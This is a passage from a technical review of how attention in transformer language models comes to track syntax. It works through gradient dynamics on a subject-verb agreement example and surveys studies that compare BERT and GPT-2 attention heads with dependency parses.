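Each matrix can therefore learn only to match what the other already represents. If W_K maps the direction for "subject" to zero, W_Q cannot yet learn to match subjects, because nothing in their keys marks them as subjects. W_K can still learn the direction if the queries before a verb are not zero, and W_Q can then start using it in the next step. If both matrices start at zero, both gradients are zero and neither matrix ever changes, even if a different match would reduce the loss.

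*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer model near such a point, where W_Q and W_K are zero and the other weights have settled. The gradient is zero there, but the point is a saddle rather than a minimum, so tiny nonzero weights grow away from it. Along the direction of growth, each matrix changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially.

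Suppose W_Q represents some property of the querying position with strength p, and W_K represents a property of the other position with strength k. Together they add pk to the attention score. If the loss favors a higher score, and each step adds 0.1k to p and 0.1p to k, then starting from p = k = 0.01, the product takes 45 steps to pass 0.5 and only four more to pass 1. A single merged matrix that gained 0.1 per step would reach 1 in 10 steps. If p and k start with opposite signs, the product still eventually turns positive, unless p = −k exactly.

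For both matrices together, one step changes their product by

ΔW_QK ≈ −η (W_Qᵀ W_Q G + G W_Kᵀ W_K)

The formula leaves out a term in η², which is negligible for a small learning rate. Saponati and colleagues give the same result in their notation and treat it as proportional to the simpler sum of outer products, but the existing weights filter each product. Because Pythia-1b's queries and keys are an eighth as long as its residual-stream vectors, the filters remove at least seven-eighths of the directions on each side. With random starting weights, the filters are multiples of the identity on average, so the first steps roughly follow −G, with considerable noise. Later steps favor directions that the attention head already uses. Vashisht and Ramaswamy show that, if the two factors start balanced in size, training them resembles training the merged matrix with a learning rate that grows as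 the matrix grows.

The score gradients also flow back through W_K to the vector at "keys", where they become part of the pre-cached signal from the loss on "are". They change the earlier layers so that this vector gains features that the attention head's queries already match. A key can therefore score higher with those queries even if the key matrix doesn't change.

### Four sentences about keys and cabinets

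An example with invented numbers shows how these formulas apply to subject-verb agreement. Each input has three tokens: a noun, "to" and another noun. The attention head's values are single numbers, +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for "to". Attention from the last noun starts with a weight of 1/3 on each token. The model chooses only between "are" and "is", whose logits are r and −r, where r is the attention head's output.

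For "keys to cabinet", the values are +1, 0 and −1, so r is 0 and each verb form gets a probability of 0.5. The correct form is "are", and the gradient of its loss is

u = −2 (1 − p("are")) = −1

Multiplying by the values gives b = (−1, 0, +1), with an average of 0. The score gradients are therefore (−1/3, 0, +1/3). Gradient descent raises the score of "keys" and lowers the score of "cabinet".

For "keys to cabinets", the values are +1, 0 and +1. The output is 2/3, and "are" already has a probability of 0.791, so u is only −0.417. This gives b = (−0.417, 0, −0.417), with an average of −0.278, and score gradients of about (−0.046, +0.093, −0.046). These gradients push the scores of both nouns up slightly, by the same amount, and push the score of "to" down.

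| Input and correct verb | Values | r | Probability of correct verb | Score gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys to cabinet **are** | +1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.333, 0, +0.333 |
| key to cabinets **is** | −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.333, 0, +0.333 |
| keys to cabinets **are** | +1, 0, +1 | +0.67 | 0.79 | −0.046, +0.093, −0.046 |
| key to cabinet **is** | −1, 0, −1 | −0.67 | 0.79 | −0.046, +0.093, −0.046 |

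Swapping singular and plural throughout a sentence leaves the score gradients the same, because the values and the error both change sign, but it changes the word vectors that those gradients multiply. Suppose the subject noun's vector is a "subject" direction plus a "number" direction if the noun is plural, or minus it if singular. The other noun's vector is a "modifier" direction plus or minus the same "number" direction, and the word "to" has its own direction. These directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

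The query comes from the last noun, so its vector contains the role "modifier" and that noun's number. A sentence is matched if its two nouns agree in number and mismatched if they differ. The next table gives the average change per sentence in each entry of the query-key matrix when half the subjects are singular and half are plural. It leaves out the learning rate, the factor √d and the filtering by W_Q and W_K.

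| Property at the query, property at the key | Mismatched sentence | Matched sentence | Three mismatched and seven matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| modifier, subject | +0.333 | +0.046 | +1.32 |
| modifier, modifier | −0.333 | +0.046 | −0.68 |
| modifier, "to" | 0 | −0.093 | −0.65 |
| modifier, number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| number, number | −0.667 | +0.093 | −1.35 |

The match with the subject direction accumulates because the subject is the helpful noun in every mismatched sentence. A general preference for plural nouns does not accumulate, because the push toward plurals from "keys to cabinet" cancels the equal push toward singulars from "key to cabinets".

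Only 32% of the subjects in Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus are plural, but the cancellation can still occur. If the same share holds for mismatched sentences, a model that has learned only this average gives "are" a probability of 0.32 when the nouns' values cancel out. Its error is then 0.68 on plural subjects and 0.32 on singular ones. Plural subjects are rarer but produce larger errors, so the two errors are equal in size when weighted by frequency (0.32 × 0.68 = 0.68 × 0.32).

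The last row of the table creates an unwanted shortcut. A negative entry for number at both positions raises the score of any noun whose number differs from that of the noun at the query. It raises the score of "keys" when the query is at "cabinet", and of "key" when the query is at "cabinets". The model can therefore find the subject in every sentence where the two nouns differ in number, without using the subject's syntactic role.

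Training on matched sentences weakens the shortcut, because in these sentences it lowers the scores of both nouns and sends attention to "to", whose value carries no information about the verb. But the effect is small, since the model already predicts these sentences fairly well. It takes about seven matched sentences to offset one mismatched sentence (0.667/0.093 ≈ 7.2). The Wikipedia sentences with a noun between subject and verb include only a little over two matched ones for each mismatched one, so the shortcut grows.

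The match with number may even grow faster than the match with the role. Using the totals in the last column, the role entries raise the score of "keys" above that of "cabinet" by 2.0 in "keys to cabinet", and the number entry adds another 2.7. This comparison depends heavily on how strongly the word vectors carry each property. If the number component were half as long, its contribution to the score would fall to a sixteenth, because its length is multiplied in four times, once each on the query and key sides when the model learns the match and again when it uses the match.

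Longer phrases can separate the shortcut from attention to the subject. In "key to cabinets in hall", the shortcut directs attention from singular "hall" to plural "cabinets", although the verb should be "is". With uniform attention over the five tokens, the score gradients are about −0.128 for "key", +0.193 for "cabinets", −0.128 for "hall" and +0.032 for each preposition. A training step on this sentence undoes about two-thirds of what a step on one mismatched sentence adds to the shortcut, and it still favors the subject over the modifiers. Whether a real model keeps the shortcut therefore depends on its data and on what its other attention heads do.

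The example is also easy because it starts from uniform attention. Suppose the attention head already put 98% of its attention on the nearest noun, "cabinet", and 1% each on "keys" and "to". The model would then give "are" a probability of only 0.13, but the score gradient for "keys" would be −0.034, about a tenth of its size under uniform attention, because the small attention weight shrinks the gradient more than the larger error increases it.

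### What has to be in place beforehand

The example assumes that the values already encode grammatical number. If every position had the same value, every b_ij would equal the average and no score would change. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) similarly shows that the query and key gradients vanish at the start of training if attention is uniform and gives every token the same output. This result holds only at the very start, because the embeddings receive a gradient by another path and soon diverge.

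Theoretical work supports the assumption that the value matrices change first. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) writes the loss of a one-layer model as a series in the size of its initial weights. The leading term that training can change contains the value and feed-forward matrices but neither W_Q nor W_K, so the query and key matrices barely change at first. Part of this delay comes from storing the query-key matrix as two small factors, W_Q and W_K. But *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) finds that the values grow first even when the two are merged into one matrix, so the factoring doesn't explain all of the delay.

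The other assumption is that the word vectors already distinguish the subject from the modifier. If they didn't, both nouns would share a single "noun" direction. The helpful noun would then push that direction up by as much as the unhelpful noun pushed it down, and the model would learn only the number shortcut from the mismatched sentences. One training step can connect a query to a role that the vectors already encode, but it can't make a role available to the first layer's keys if the vectors don't encode it.

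The label "subject" is also too specific for the direction in the example, which stands for everything the first noun has in common across the four sentences, including its position and the absence of a preposition before it. The gradient would reinforce all of these cues in proportion to how strongly the vectors carry them, and nothing in these four sentences would make it reinforce grammatical role more than the other cues.

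The calculation also uses plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step separately. So the signs of the pushes in the tables are a better guide to real training than their relative sizes.

### How scores and values strengthen each other

Training changes the values at the same time as the scores. The gradient for a value adds up the errors of all positions that attend to it:

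∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i a_ij u_i

*Reversed Attention* (2024) describes the same weighted sum in GPT models. A training step moves v_j against this sum, so positions that attend more strongly to j have more influence on how v_j changes.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that this creates a feedback loop. If the value at "keys" helps the prediction at "cabinet", the score between them rises and so does the attention weight. The error at "cabinet" then has more influence on the value at "keys", so the value becomes more helpful for that prediction and the score rises again. When one position accounts for most of the attention to a value, a step on the value reduces that position's loss by about η a_ij² |u_i|². For the same error, raising the weight from 20%, an equal share among five words, to 78% makes the reduction about 15 times as large. If several positions attend to the same value and their errors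 point in different directions, the step on the value is a compromise between them and the gain is smaller.

The model computes all the values with W_V, so a change to this matrix affects them together. A change that strengthens plurality in the value of "keys" also strengthens it in the values of other plural nouns, including distractors. The loop can therefore make a distractor more harmful while making the subject more useful, which increases the training pressure for scores that separate the two.

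In the example, different sentences start the two halves of the loop. Suppose the values do not yet encode number and attention is uniform. Training on "keys to cabinet are" then raises the values of plural and singular nouns by the same amount, so W_V does not learn to distinguish them. Training on "keys to cabinets are" raises the values of two plurals, and training on "key to cabinet is" lowers the values of two singulars. These matched sentences, and simple ones such as "keys are", make the values encode number. Mismatched sentences such as "keys to cabinet are" produce score gradients only after that, in proportion to how strongly the values encode number.

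Once attention leans toward the subject, the mismatched sentences also strengthen the number signal in the values. With weights of 1/2 on "keys" and 1/4 on each of the other tokens, "keys to cabinet are" adds about 0.19 to the strength of that signal, before multiplying by the learning rate. If attention leans toward the nearest noun instead, with 1/2 on "cabinet" and 1/4 on each of the others, the same sentence subtracts about 0.31. The feedback between attention and values amplifies whichever tendency is already present, so an early preference for the nearest noun can hold back both attention to the subject and the number signal in the values.

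Vashisht and Ramaswamy solve the loop exactly in a simpler setting. Each of their sequences belongs to one of M classes and contains some tokens that reveal the class, among others that reveal nothing. The model has one layer and merged matrices that start at zero. Its training then comes down to two numbers, the strength μ_V of the output-value matrix and the strength μ_QK of the query-key matrix:

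dμ_V/dt ∝ α / (exp(α μ_V) + M − 1)

dμ_QK/dt ∝ α (1 − α) μ_V / (exp(α μ_V) + M − 1)

Here α is the share of attention on the informative tokens, and it rises with the query-key strength μ_QK. μ_QK can't grow until μ_V is above zero, and μ_V grows faster when more attention goes to the informative tokens. This loop slows as the predictions improve, because the denominator increases, and as attention concentrates, because the factor 1 − α approaches zero. This setting has only one kind of informative token, so the loop has no shortcut to amplify.

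Agarwal and colleagues ran the loop on a small attention head with five positions, random input vectors and random labels. Over about 100 steps, the loss fell and attention concentrated on a few positions for each query. The labels were random, so the head had no general rule to learn. Attention can sharpen just from fitting the training examples, so sharp attention alone does not show that a model has found a pattern in the language.

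They also trained an attention head on sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol depends on the one before. Multiplying the value matrix's learning rate by ten lowered the loss after 1,000 steps from 2.058 to 1.970. On average, this version reached the final loss of ordinary training in 430 steps. This fits the idea that slow learning of the values slows learning of the scores, but the comparison did not include a run with a higher learning rate for all the matrices, so larger steps may explain some of the gain.

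## Attention heads that match dependency relations

Prediction errors can strengthen a match between a verb's query and its subject's key, but they can also strengthen matches on number or position. Researchers can find out which matches a trained model has by comparing its attention weights with sentences that linguists have parsed. Most of the early studies that did this, between 2019 and 2021, examined BERT. Because BERT is an old model trained to predict masked words, these results are part of the field's history and don't describe next-token models. Later studies use the same basic test.

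### Treating an attention head as a classifier

Clark and colleagues treat each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller version of BERT as a classifier that needs no training. For any word, the classifier picks the other word to which that word attends most. For example, if "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet open the door" gives 40% of its attention to "open" and less to every other word, the classifier picks "open", the correct governor of "keys".

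BERT splits about 8% of the words in this data into pieces. To get one weight per pair of words, Clark and colleagues add up the attention going to a word's pieces and average the attention coming from them. They also ignore attention to the markers that BERT places at the start and end of each text. The end marker receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, possibly because an attention head attends to it when the head's function does not apply to a word. In one head that links objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the marker. The classifier still picks a word in these cases, even if every word receives very little attention.

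Clark and colleagues compare each attention head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at whatever distance works best for the relation. For subjects, the baseline picks the next word, which is correct for "keys open" but not for "keys to the cabinet open". Some attention heads behave much like this baseline. Nine of BERT's heads put more than half of their attention on either the previous word or the next one.

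The table gives the results for parsed newspaper text. The annotation scheme is older than Universal Dependencies and makes "cabinet" depend on "to". The last column, calculated from the other two, is a lower bound on how many of the cases that the fixed offset misses are found by the attention head, as a share of those cases. The bound assumes that the head also finds every case that the offset finds.

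| Relation | Best attention head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) | Share of other cases found, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the keys") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Object of a verb ("open the door") | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was opened") | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
| Object of a preposition ("to the cabinet") | 76.3 | 34.6 | 64 |
| Adjective ("rusty keys") | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("cabinet keys") | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |
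| Preposition ("keys to") | 66.7 | 61.8 | 13 |
| Subject ("keys open") | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24 |
| Clause as object ("know that it opens") | 48.8 | 12.4 | 42 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 | 11 |

The evidence is much stronger for objects than for subjects. One attention head finds at least 78% of the objects that are not at the most common distance from their verb, but the best head for subjects may find only about a quarter of the subjects that aren't right before their governor.

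Clark and colleagues tested both directions of attention. For every relation in the table except objects of prepositions, results were best when the dependent attended to its governor. They suggest that this direction is easier because a word has only one governor but may have several dependents. The 58.5% for subjects therefore measures attention from nouns to their verbs, whereas a next-token model predicting a verb has to attend back to the subject.

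### Combining all the attention heads

No single attention head comes close to parsing whole sentences, but different heads track different relations. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a small parser, a program that finds each word's governor, on the weights of all 144 heads. It computes the probability that word i is the governor of word j as

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σ_h (w_h a_ij^h + u_h a_ji^h))

where a_ij^h is the attention weight from i to j in attention head h, and w_h and u_h are trained numbers that set how much each direction counts. In a second version, these numbers depend on the two words, through ready-made word vectors called GloVe. The parser can then rely on the determiner head for a pair such as "the" and "cat".

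| Information given to the parser | Attachment score (%) |
|---|---|
| None: always pick the next word to the right | 26 |
| Word vectors and attention from a BERT with mostly random weights | 30 |
| Word vectors and the distance between the words | 58 |
| Attention only | 61 |
| Word vectors and attention | 77 |

The score of 77 shows that BERT's attention weights contain a lot of information about dependencies, and the result for random weights shows that this information comes from training. But the parser learned from labeled sentences which attention heads to use for which words, so BERT itself may never combine the weights in this way. A parser that uses only word vectors and distance also scores just 19 points lower.

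Clark and colleagues say they want to find out what the model has learned, not to explain its predictions. Whether attention weights can explain predictions is a separate dispute.

### From single links to whole trees

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained longer on more text. They counted a link as correct in either direction. BERT's best head for subjects found 60.7% of them, compared with 40.4% for the best fixed offset. Its best head for objects found 86.4%, compared with 40.5% for the best fixed offset. With random weights, the figures for BERT were 16.8% for subjects and 12.9% for objects.

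RoBERTa does better than BERT on many language tasks, but its best attention heads found only 50.2% of subjects and 69.3% of objects. A better model can therefore have attention patterns that match the annotation less closely.

Htut and colleagues also looked for an attention head that contains a complete parse. They gave a standard algorithm the correct root and used it to find the tree of links with the highest total attention. The resulting trees were usually only slightly better than a chain that links each word to its neighbor, even though the chain was built without the correct root. They conclude that BERT has attention heads that specialize in certain relations but none that parses whole sentences.

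*Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) notes that the results are weak partly because several attention heads can share a relation. One head in layer 3 links adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, while another in layer 7 handles longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". Two other heads similarly divide objects by distance. A head that seems to match a role may therefore match it only at a certain distance.

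Limisiewicz and colleagues averaged the weights of up to four attention heads for each relation and direction. They chose the heads using 1,000 parsed sentences and tested them on different sentences, so the results don't depend on picking whichever head happened to score best on the test. For verbs attending to their subjects, accuracy rose from 62.7% with one head to 76.0% with four, compared with 45.8% for a fixed offset. The trees improved as well:

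| Method | Attachment score (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain of neighboring words | 35.5 |
| One attention head per relation and direction | 37.4 |
| Four attention heads per direction, the same for all relations | 51.2 |
| Up to four attention heads per relation and direction | 52.0 |

Most of the gain came from averaging, since choosing separate attention heads for each relation added less than one point. All of these methods were also given the correct root.

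Before measuring single relations, Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the annotation to fit patterns they had seen in BERT. In "The keys are rusty", for example, BERT's attention treats "are" rather than "rusty" as the governor of "keys". Without the changes, the 76.0% for subjects would have been 70.1%, so part of the higher figure comes from fitting the annotation to the model. The mismatch is still informative, because the form of "are" depends on the subject. Nothing in training to predict words favors an annotator's convention over a link that helps with prediction.

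### Beyond English

Because English word order is fairly rigid, an attention head can find many dependencies by position alone. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021), Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues therefore tested a multilingual version of BERT on parallel texts in 18 languages. For each head, they multiplied the two attention weights between each pair of words and extracted the best tree from the products, ignoring the direction of its links.

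In every language, the best attention head scored higher than a chain of neighboring words. The margin averaged about six points, ranging from one in French, Italian and Chinese to 13 in Czech and German. In English, the head scored 47% and the chain 36%, a clearer difference than Htut and colleagues found, possibly because the product combines evidence from both directions. But the result depends on how researchers build the trees. Limisiewicz and colleagues also used a multilingual BERT, but their method produced worse trees than the chain for Turkish and Korean.

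The results for subjects are more convincing. A single attention head recovered 60% of subject links in English and 52% in Hindi, while the best fixed offsets recovered 39% and 10%. Hindi usually puts the object between the subject and the verb, so no single distance works well. The head must be using something other than distance. It might be using an abstract subject role, but it could also be using a cue such as the small word that often follows a Hindi noun to mark its role.

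Ravishankar and colleagues then connected the model to a parser and trained them together on labeled sentences. In each separate run, they updated only one kind of matrix in BERT. The table shows how well the best attention head's tree matched the annotation after training. The averages over the 18 languages are calculated from their results.

| Matrices updated in BERT | English (%) | Average of 18 languages (%) |
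|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47 | 49 |
| Keys | 53 | 55 |
| Queries | 66 | 63 |
| Queries and keys | 65 | 63 |
| Values | 64 | 64 |
| Dense layers | 60 | 60 |
| All | 71 | 66 |

Ravishankar and colleagues were surprised that updating the values worked as well as updating the queries and keys, which produce the attention weights. But the values in one layer change the vectors from which later layers compute their queries and keys. Attention can therefore follow grammar more closely even if W_Q and W_K stay the same, as long as earlier layers provide better input.

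The large gap between queries and keys could mean that the keys already marked the useful properties and the queries only had to learn to match them. This is uncertain because the article assigns keys to the attending word, the reverse of the usual definition. The trees also come from sentences the model trained on, so the scores measure what attention can learn to represent, not how well it would do on new text.

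### Grammar or familiar word pairs

An attention head could link "keys" to "open" because the two words often occur together. *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility with the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The tests covered four dependency relations, including subject and object, and one relation between expressions that refer to the same thing.

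For each relation, an attention head scored a point when the correct dependent was among the three words it linked most strongly to the governor. The researchers kept the five most accurate heads for each relation. They then built two control sets on which a head that tracks grammar should do badly. One makes a sentence ungrammatical by replacing a word with a related form, for example by changing "members introduced legislation" to "members introduction legislation". The other pairs the governor with an unrelated word from the same sentence and wrongly labels the pair as, say, verb and subject.

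They also made a set of correct relations between unfamiliar word pairs by replacing each dependent with a word of the same class that occurs with the governor fewer than five times in Wikipedia. Finally, they ranked the attention heads again, moving down those that did well on the control sets.

| Test set | BERT, ordinary ranking (%) | BERT, with controls (%) | RoBERTa, ordinary ranking (%) | RoBERTa, with controls (%) |
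|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct relations | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Correct relations, unfamiliar pairs | 41.4 | 45.2 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| Wrong word form (lower is better) | 67.8 | 53.4 | 64.9 | 47.0 |
| Unrelated words (lower is better) | 18.2 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.9 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the usual test favors attention heads that respond to frequent word pairs, whether or not the words are related. Their best evidence is the drop of 13 to 18 points on unfamiliar pairs. The control sets are harder to interpret. "Introduction" stands where a verb should be, so an attention head that relies on the surrounding grammar might still link it to "members". For unrelated words, three random guesses in a sentence of 25 words would include the right one about 12.5% of the time, so 18% is not far above chance.

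The drop on unfamiliar pairs also depends on how researchers measure the link. Ma and colleagues tried a second method, which hides the governor and finds the word whose attention changes most. With this method and the ordinary ranking, accuracy was higher on unfamiliar pairs than on the original pairs, by about 3 points for BERT and 13 for RoBERTa.

Accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to which attention heads track grammar. The heads selected with the controls did about as well as the original ones on correct relations, but made fewer links on the control sets. When Ma and colleagues split the sentences by length, number of clauses or distance between the words, rankings based on ordinary text agreed only weakly across subsets. Rankings that used both controls agreed much more closely.

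### What a causal mask changes

Research on syntax in language models still relies heavily on BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles released by the end of July 2025. Of these, 59% studied only models with two-sided context and 28% studied only next-token models. BERT accounted for 30% of the results. Next-token models have become more common in recent years, but conclusions about attention and grammar are often still based on the older work.

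With a causal mask, only the later of two related words can attend to the other. In "The keys open the door", the verb "open" can attend to its subject "keys", and the object "door" can attend to the verb. The next table sorts Limisiewicz and colleagues' results for single attention heads in BERT by whether a causal mask would allow each link in the usual English word order.

| Relation | Link that a causal mask allows | BERT, this direction (%) | BERT, opposite direction (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
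|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | verb to subject | 62.7 | 56.2 | 45.8 |
| Object | object to verb | 84.9 | 68.6 | 39.2 |
| Determiner | noun to determiner | 62.3 | 95.2 | 56.5 |
| Adjective | noun to adjective | 77.5 | 90.6 | 78.3 |
| Preposition marking a noun | noun to preposition | 67.1 | 83.0 | 36.4 |

The causal mask in a next-token model stops tokens from attending to later ones, which rules out some of BERT's most accurate patterns, such as "the" attending to the noun after it. For subjects and objects, BERT is more accurate in the direction the mask allows, from the later word to the earlier one. BERT's accuracy figures don't predict how well a next-token model would do, since BERT computes each query and key with the whole sentence available, including later words.

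The direction can also change within a language. In "Are the keys here?", the subject comes after "are", so "keys" can attend to "are" but not the other way around. Because the query-key matrix is directed, a next-token model would have to learn a separate match for each order of subject and verb.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapt the classifier test to GPT-2 and Pythia by using whichever direction of attention exists between two words. To guess the governor of "keys", they compare the attention from "keys" to each earlier word and from each later word to "keys", and choose the word with the largest weight. They combine the best attention heads for each relation into one attachment score, which rises abruptly early in training.

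This version doesn't always show where a verb attends most. If "open" gives 50% of its attention to "cabinet" and 30% to "keys", and no other word has a stronger link with "keys", the method correctly picks "open" as the governor of "keys" even though the verb attends more to "cabinet". The compared weights also come from different softmaxes, and words early in a text tend to have larger weights because they have fewer positions to attend to. Aoyama and Wilcox got similar results after correcting for this.

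Another solution is to leave out relations that the mask makes untestable in the chosen direction. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) measures attention only from a governor back to an earlier dependent. In its collection of English stories, this left 2,804 links to a first argument, such as a verb's subject, but only 315 to a second argument, such as its object. A test in this direction therefore provides little evidence about objects, for which BERT gives some of the clearest results.

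### GPT-2 and later next-token models

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) examined the smallest GPT-2 model on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They calculated the share of each attention head's total attention that runs between words in a dependency relation, rather than picking one word at a time. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention on average, apparently because heads attend to it by default when no other token is relevant.

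Attention matched dependencies best in the middle layers. But the attention head with the highest match, 42%, attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. In this collection, 42% of neighboring token pairs are in a dependency relation, so position explains the whole score. Attention heads that attended further back matched dependencies less well. Position alone would produce this pattern, because only 7% of token pairs five positions apart are related, and 2% of those ten apart.

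Vig and Belinkov also looked at the sentences in which each attention head gave a single token the most attention. In layer 11, they found a head that attends from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun. In the phrase "prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", it attends from "Germany" to "prospects". The next word is "appeared", and Vig and Belinkov suggest that the main noun helps to predict it.

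Next-token training directly rewards this lookup because "prospects" is the subject of the coming verb, but a dependency test would count it as a mistake because "Germany" depends on "war". The standard test can therefore give a perfect score to attention that is unaffected by the text and no credit to a head that finds the subject when it is needed to predict the verb. However, the evidence for this head is limited to a few example sentences, which don't show whether it responds to the subject role or to something else about the noun.

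In later work on GPT-2, Africa also reports attention heads whose queries at the verb's position strongly match keys at the subject, and others that spread their attention over all earlier words. But attention from the verb to the subject comes too late to affect the choice of verb.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) points out that few studies of this kind have checked whether the model uses the links they find. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a next-token model that can translate, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found attention heads that consistently link relevant words but have little effect on the result. Raising the attention on these links to 99% did not improve accuracy, and lowering it did not clearly reduce accuracy, perhaps because other heads attend to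 the same words.

In a much smaller model, a single attention link can be essential. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, that learned subject-verb agreement from artificial sentences. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. In the fourth run, the other layer carried part of the information.

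## What is learned first: word associations, then syntactic patterns

At the start of training, no attention head links verbs to their subjects, because the query and key matrices are random and attention is close to uniform. Training can't usefully adjust the attention scores until the values carry useful information. A model should therefore learn which words go together before it learns to attend according to grammatical relations. Several mathematical analyses derive the early stage from simplified models, and researchers have observed the later stage by testing copies of real models saved during training.

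### Knowing what a word predicts before knowing where to look

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) proposed a two-stage account of this kind for translation models built from recurrent networks in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. Attention in these models links each output word to words in the source sentence. For each source position, they compute the probability the model would assign to the correct output word if it attended only to that position. A high probability for "keys" at the German word "Schlüssel" means the model has learned to associate the two words. On their account, the model learns such pairs while attention is still uniform, and attention then moves to the positions whose words predict the correct output. The score gradient similarly raises the score of any position whose value helps more than average.

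Learning the pairs requires only counting. For a simplified model that averages the vectors of all the source words, Snell and colleagues show that the link from source word i to output word o initially grows in proportion to

C_io − (the average of C_io' over all output words o')

Here C_io increases by 1/L each time the two words appear in the same sentence pair, where L is the number of source words. It therefore grows faster for a word's common translations than for the rest of the vocabulary.

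To check whether this knowledge can develop without learned attention, they trained models with attention kept uniform and ranked the source positions by how well each predicted the correct output. On German talks translated into English, the position that a normally trained model attended to most was in the top 5% of this ranking for 36% of output words, compared with about 7% by chance. The opposite order worked much less well when they tested it in text classifiers by training only the attention layer and keeping everything else at its random starting values. On six datasets, the resulting attention agreed with ordinary attention in 8 to 19% of cases, compared with 18 to 65% for the ranking from uniform attention.

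They also built a task that blocks the counting stage. The model has to copy its input, which is always a reordering of the same 40 words. Each input word then occurs equally often with each output word, so the counts don't show which words belong together. Over 20 random starts, the model sometimes failed to learn to copy. When each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, it learned every time. Blocking the counts made learning attention unreliable, but the abstract's claim that the model cannot learn the blocked task is too strong, since some runs succeeded.

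Learning the word pairs is also not enough. In another task, the inputs again drew on 60 words, but the model had to reorder every input by the same random permutation. The word pairs were just as easy to learn as in ordinary copying, yet the model always failed because it could not learn which input word to attend to at each step. Snell and colleagues attribute this to recurrent networks' built-in bias toward moving through the source from left to right, so a transformer might do better. Similarly, in agreement, a model could learn that "keys" goes with "are" long before it learns to find the right noun in a sentence with several.

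Eliciting the correct output also doesn't always work best when all attention goes to the single most predictive word. In one of their examples with three possible outputs, one position gives the correct output a probability of 1/3, while two others each give it less than 1% because each strongly favors a different wrong output. Splitting attention equally between those two cancels these preferences and raises the probability of the correct output to 86%. They found that such cases are rare in real translation data.

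### Which words attract attention in a small transformer

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, analyzed how attention moves away from uniform in a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token. They assume that the output layer learns much faster than the query-key matrix, so their result describes the consequences of this learning order but doesn't explain it. They also assume very long inputs and leave out positional encoding.

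In this model, words that come before many different next words lose attention, and words that come before only one gain it. Suppose the last word is "cabinet" and the next is either "is" or "are". "The" and "to" come before both verbs, so they lose attention, while "keys" comes only before "are" and gains it. If several words come only before "are", the ones that occur most often with "cabinet" gain the most attention. These changes then slow down so much that the attention weights are almost fixed, with attention still spread over more than one word.

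Real text is less clear-cut, because almost any word can precede many others. The model also can't represent a subject. Because it has no information about word order, it makes the same prediction after "The keys by the box in the cabinet" as after "The box by the keys in the cabinet", although "are" should follow the first and "is" the second. It also learns to ignore function words such as "to" and "by", although a deeper model needs them to identify the subject.

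*Birth of a Transformer* reports a similar order of learning in a two-layer model. In its artificial sequences, most tokens follow the previous one with fixed probabilities, but the token after certain trigger tokens depends on the individual sequence. The model learned those fixed probabilities quickly. It took longer to develop an induction head, an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so that the model can predict the same token again.

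### Three statistics behind the early query-key matrix

These analyses rely on artificial data or simplified models. Im and colleagues instead start from the statistics of ordinary text and derive what each matrix of a transformer should contain early in training. Their transformer has several attention layers, a causal mask and a learned attention bias for each distance between words, but no feed-forward blocks. Each word has its own dimension, so each entry of the query-key matrix is the score for a pair of words. The derivation uses three tables of word statistics.

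The bigram table records which words directly follow which. With V words in the vocabulary, its entry for word j following word i is

B_ij = P(i) × (P(j | i) − 1/V)

where P(i) is the frequency of word i. The entry is positive if j follows i more often than a random word would.

The interchangeability table, S = BᵀB, compares words by what comes before them. Leaving out the 1/V terms, its entry for words m and n is

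S_mn ≈ Σ_l P(l)² P(m | l) P(n | l)

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text, and "keys" and "cabinet" each follow it 2% of the time. Then "the" contributes 0.05² × 0.02 × 0.02, or one in a million, to the entry for "keys" and "cabinet". It contributes nothing to the entry for "keys" and "went", because "went" doesn't follow "the". Words that can fill the same slot therefore have large entries for each other. In TinyStories, the words most interchangeable with "happy" include "sad", "excited" and "proud", and the words most interchangeable with "wanted" include "saw", "asked" and "ran".

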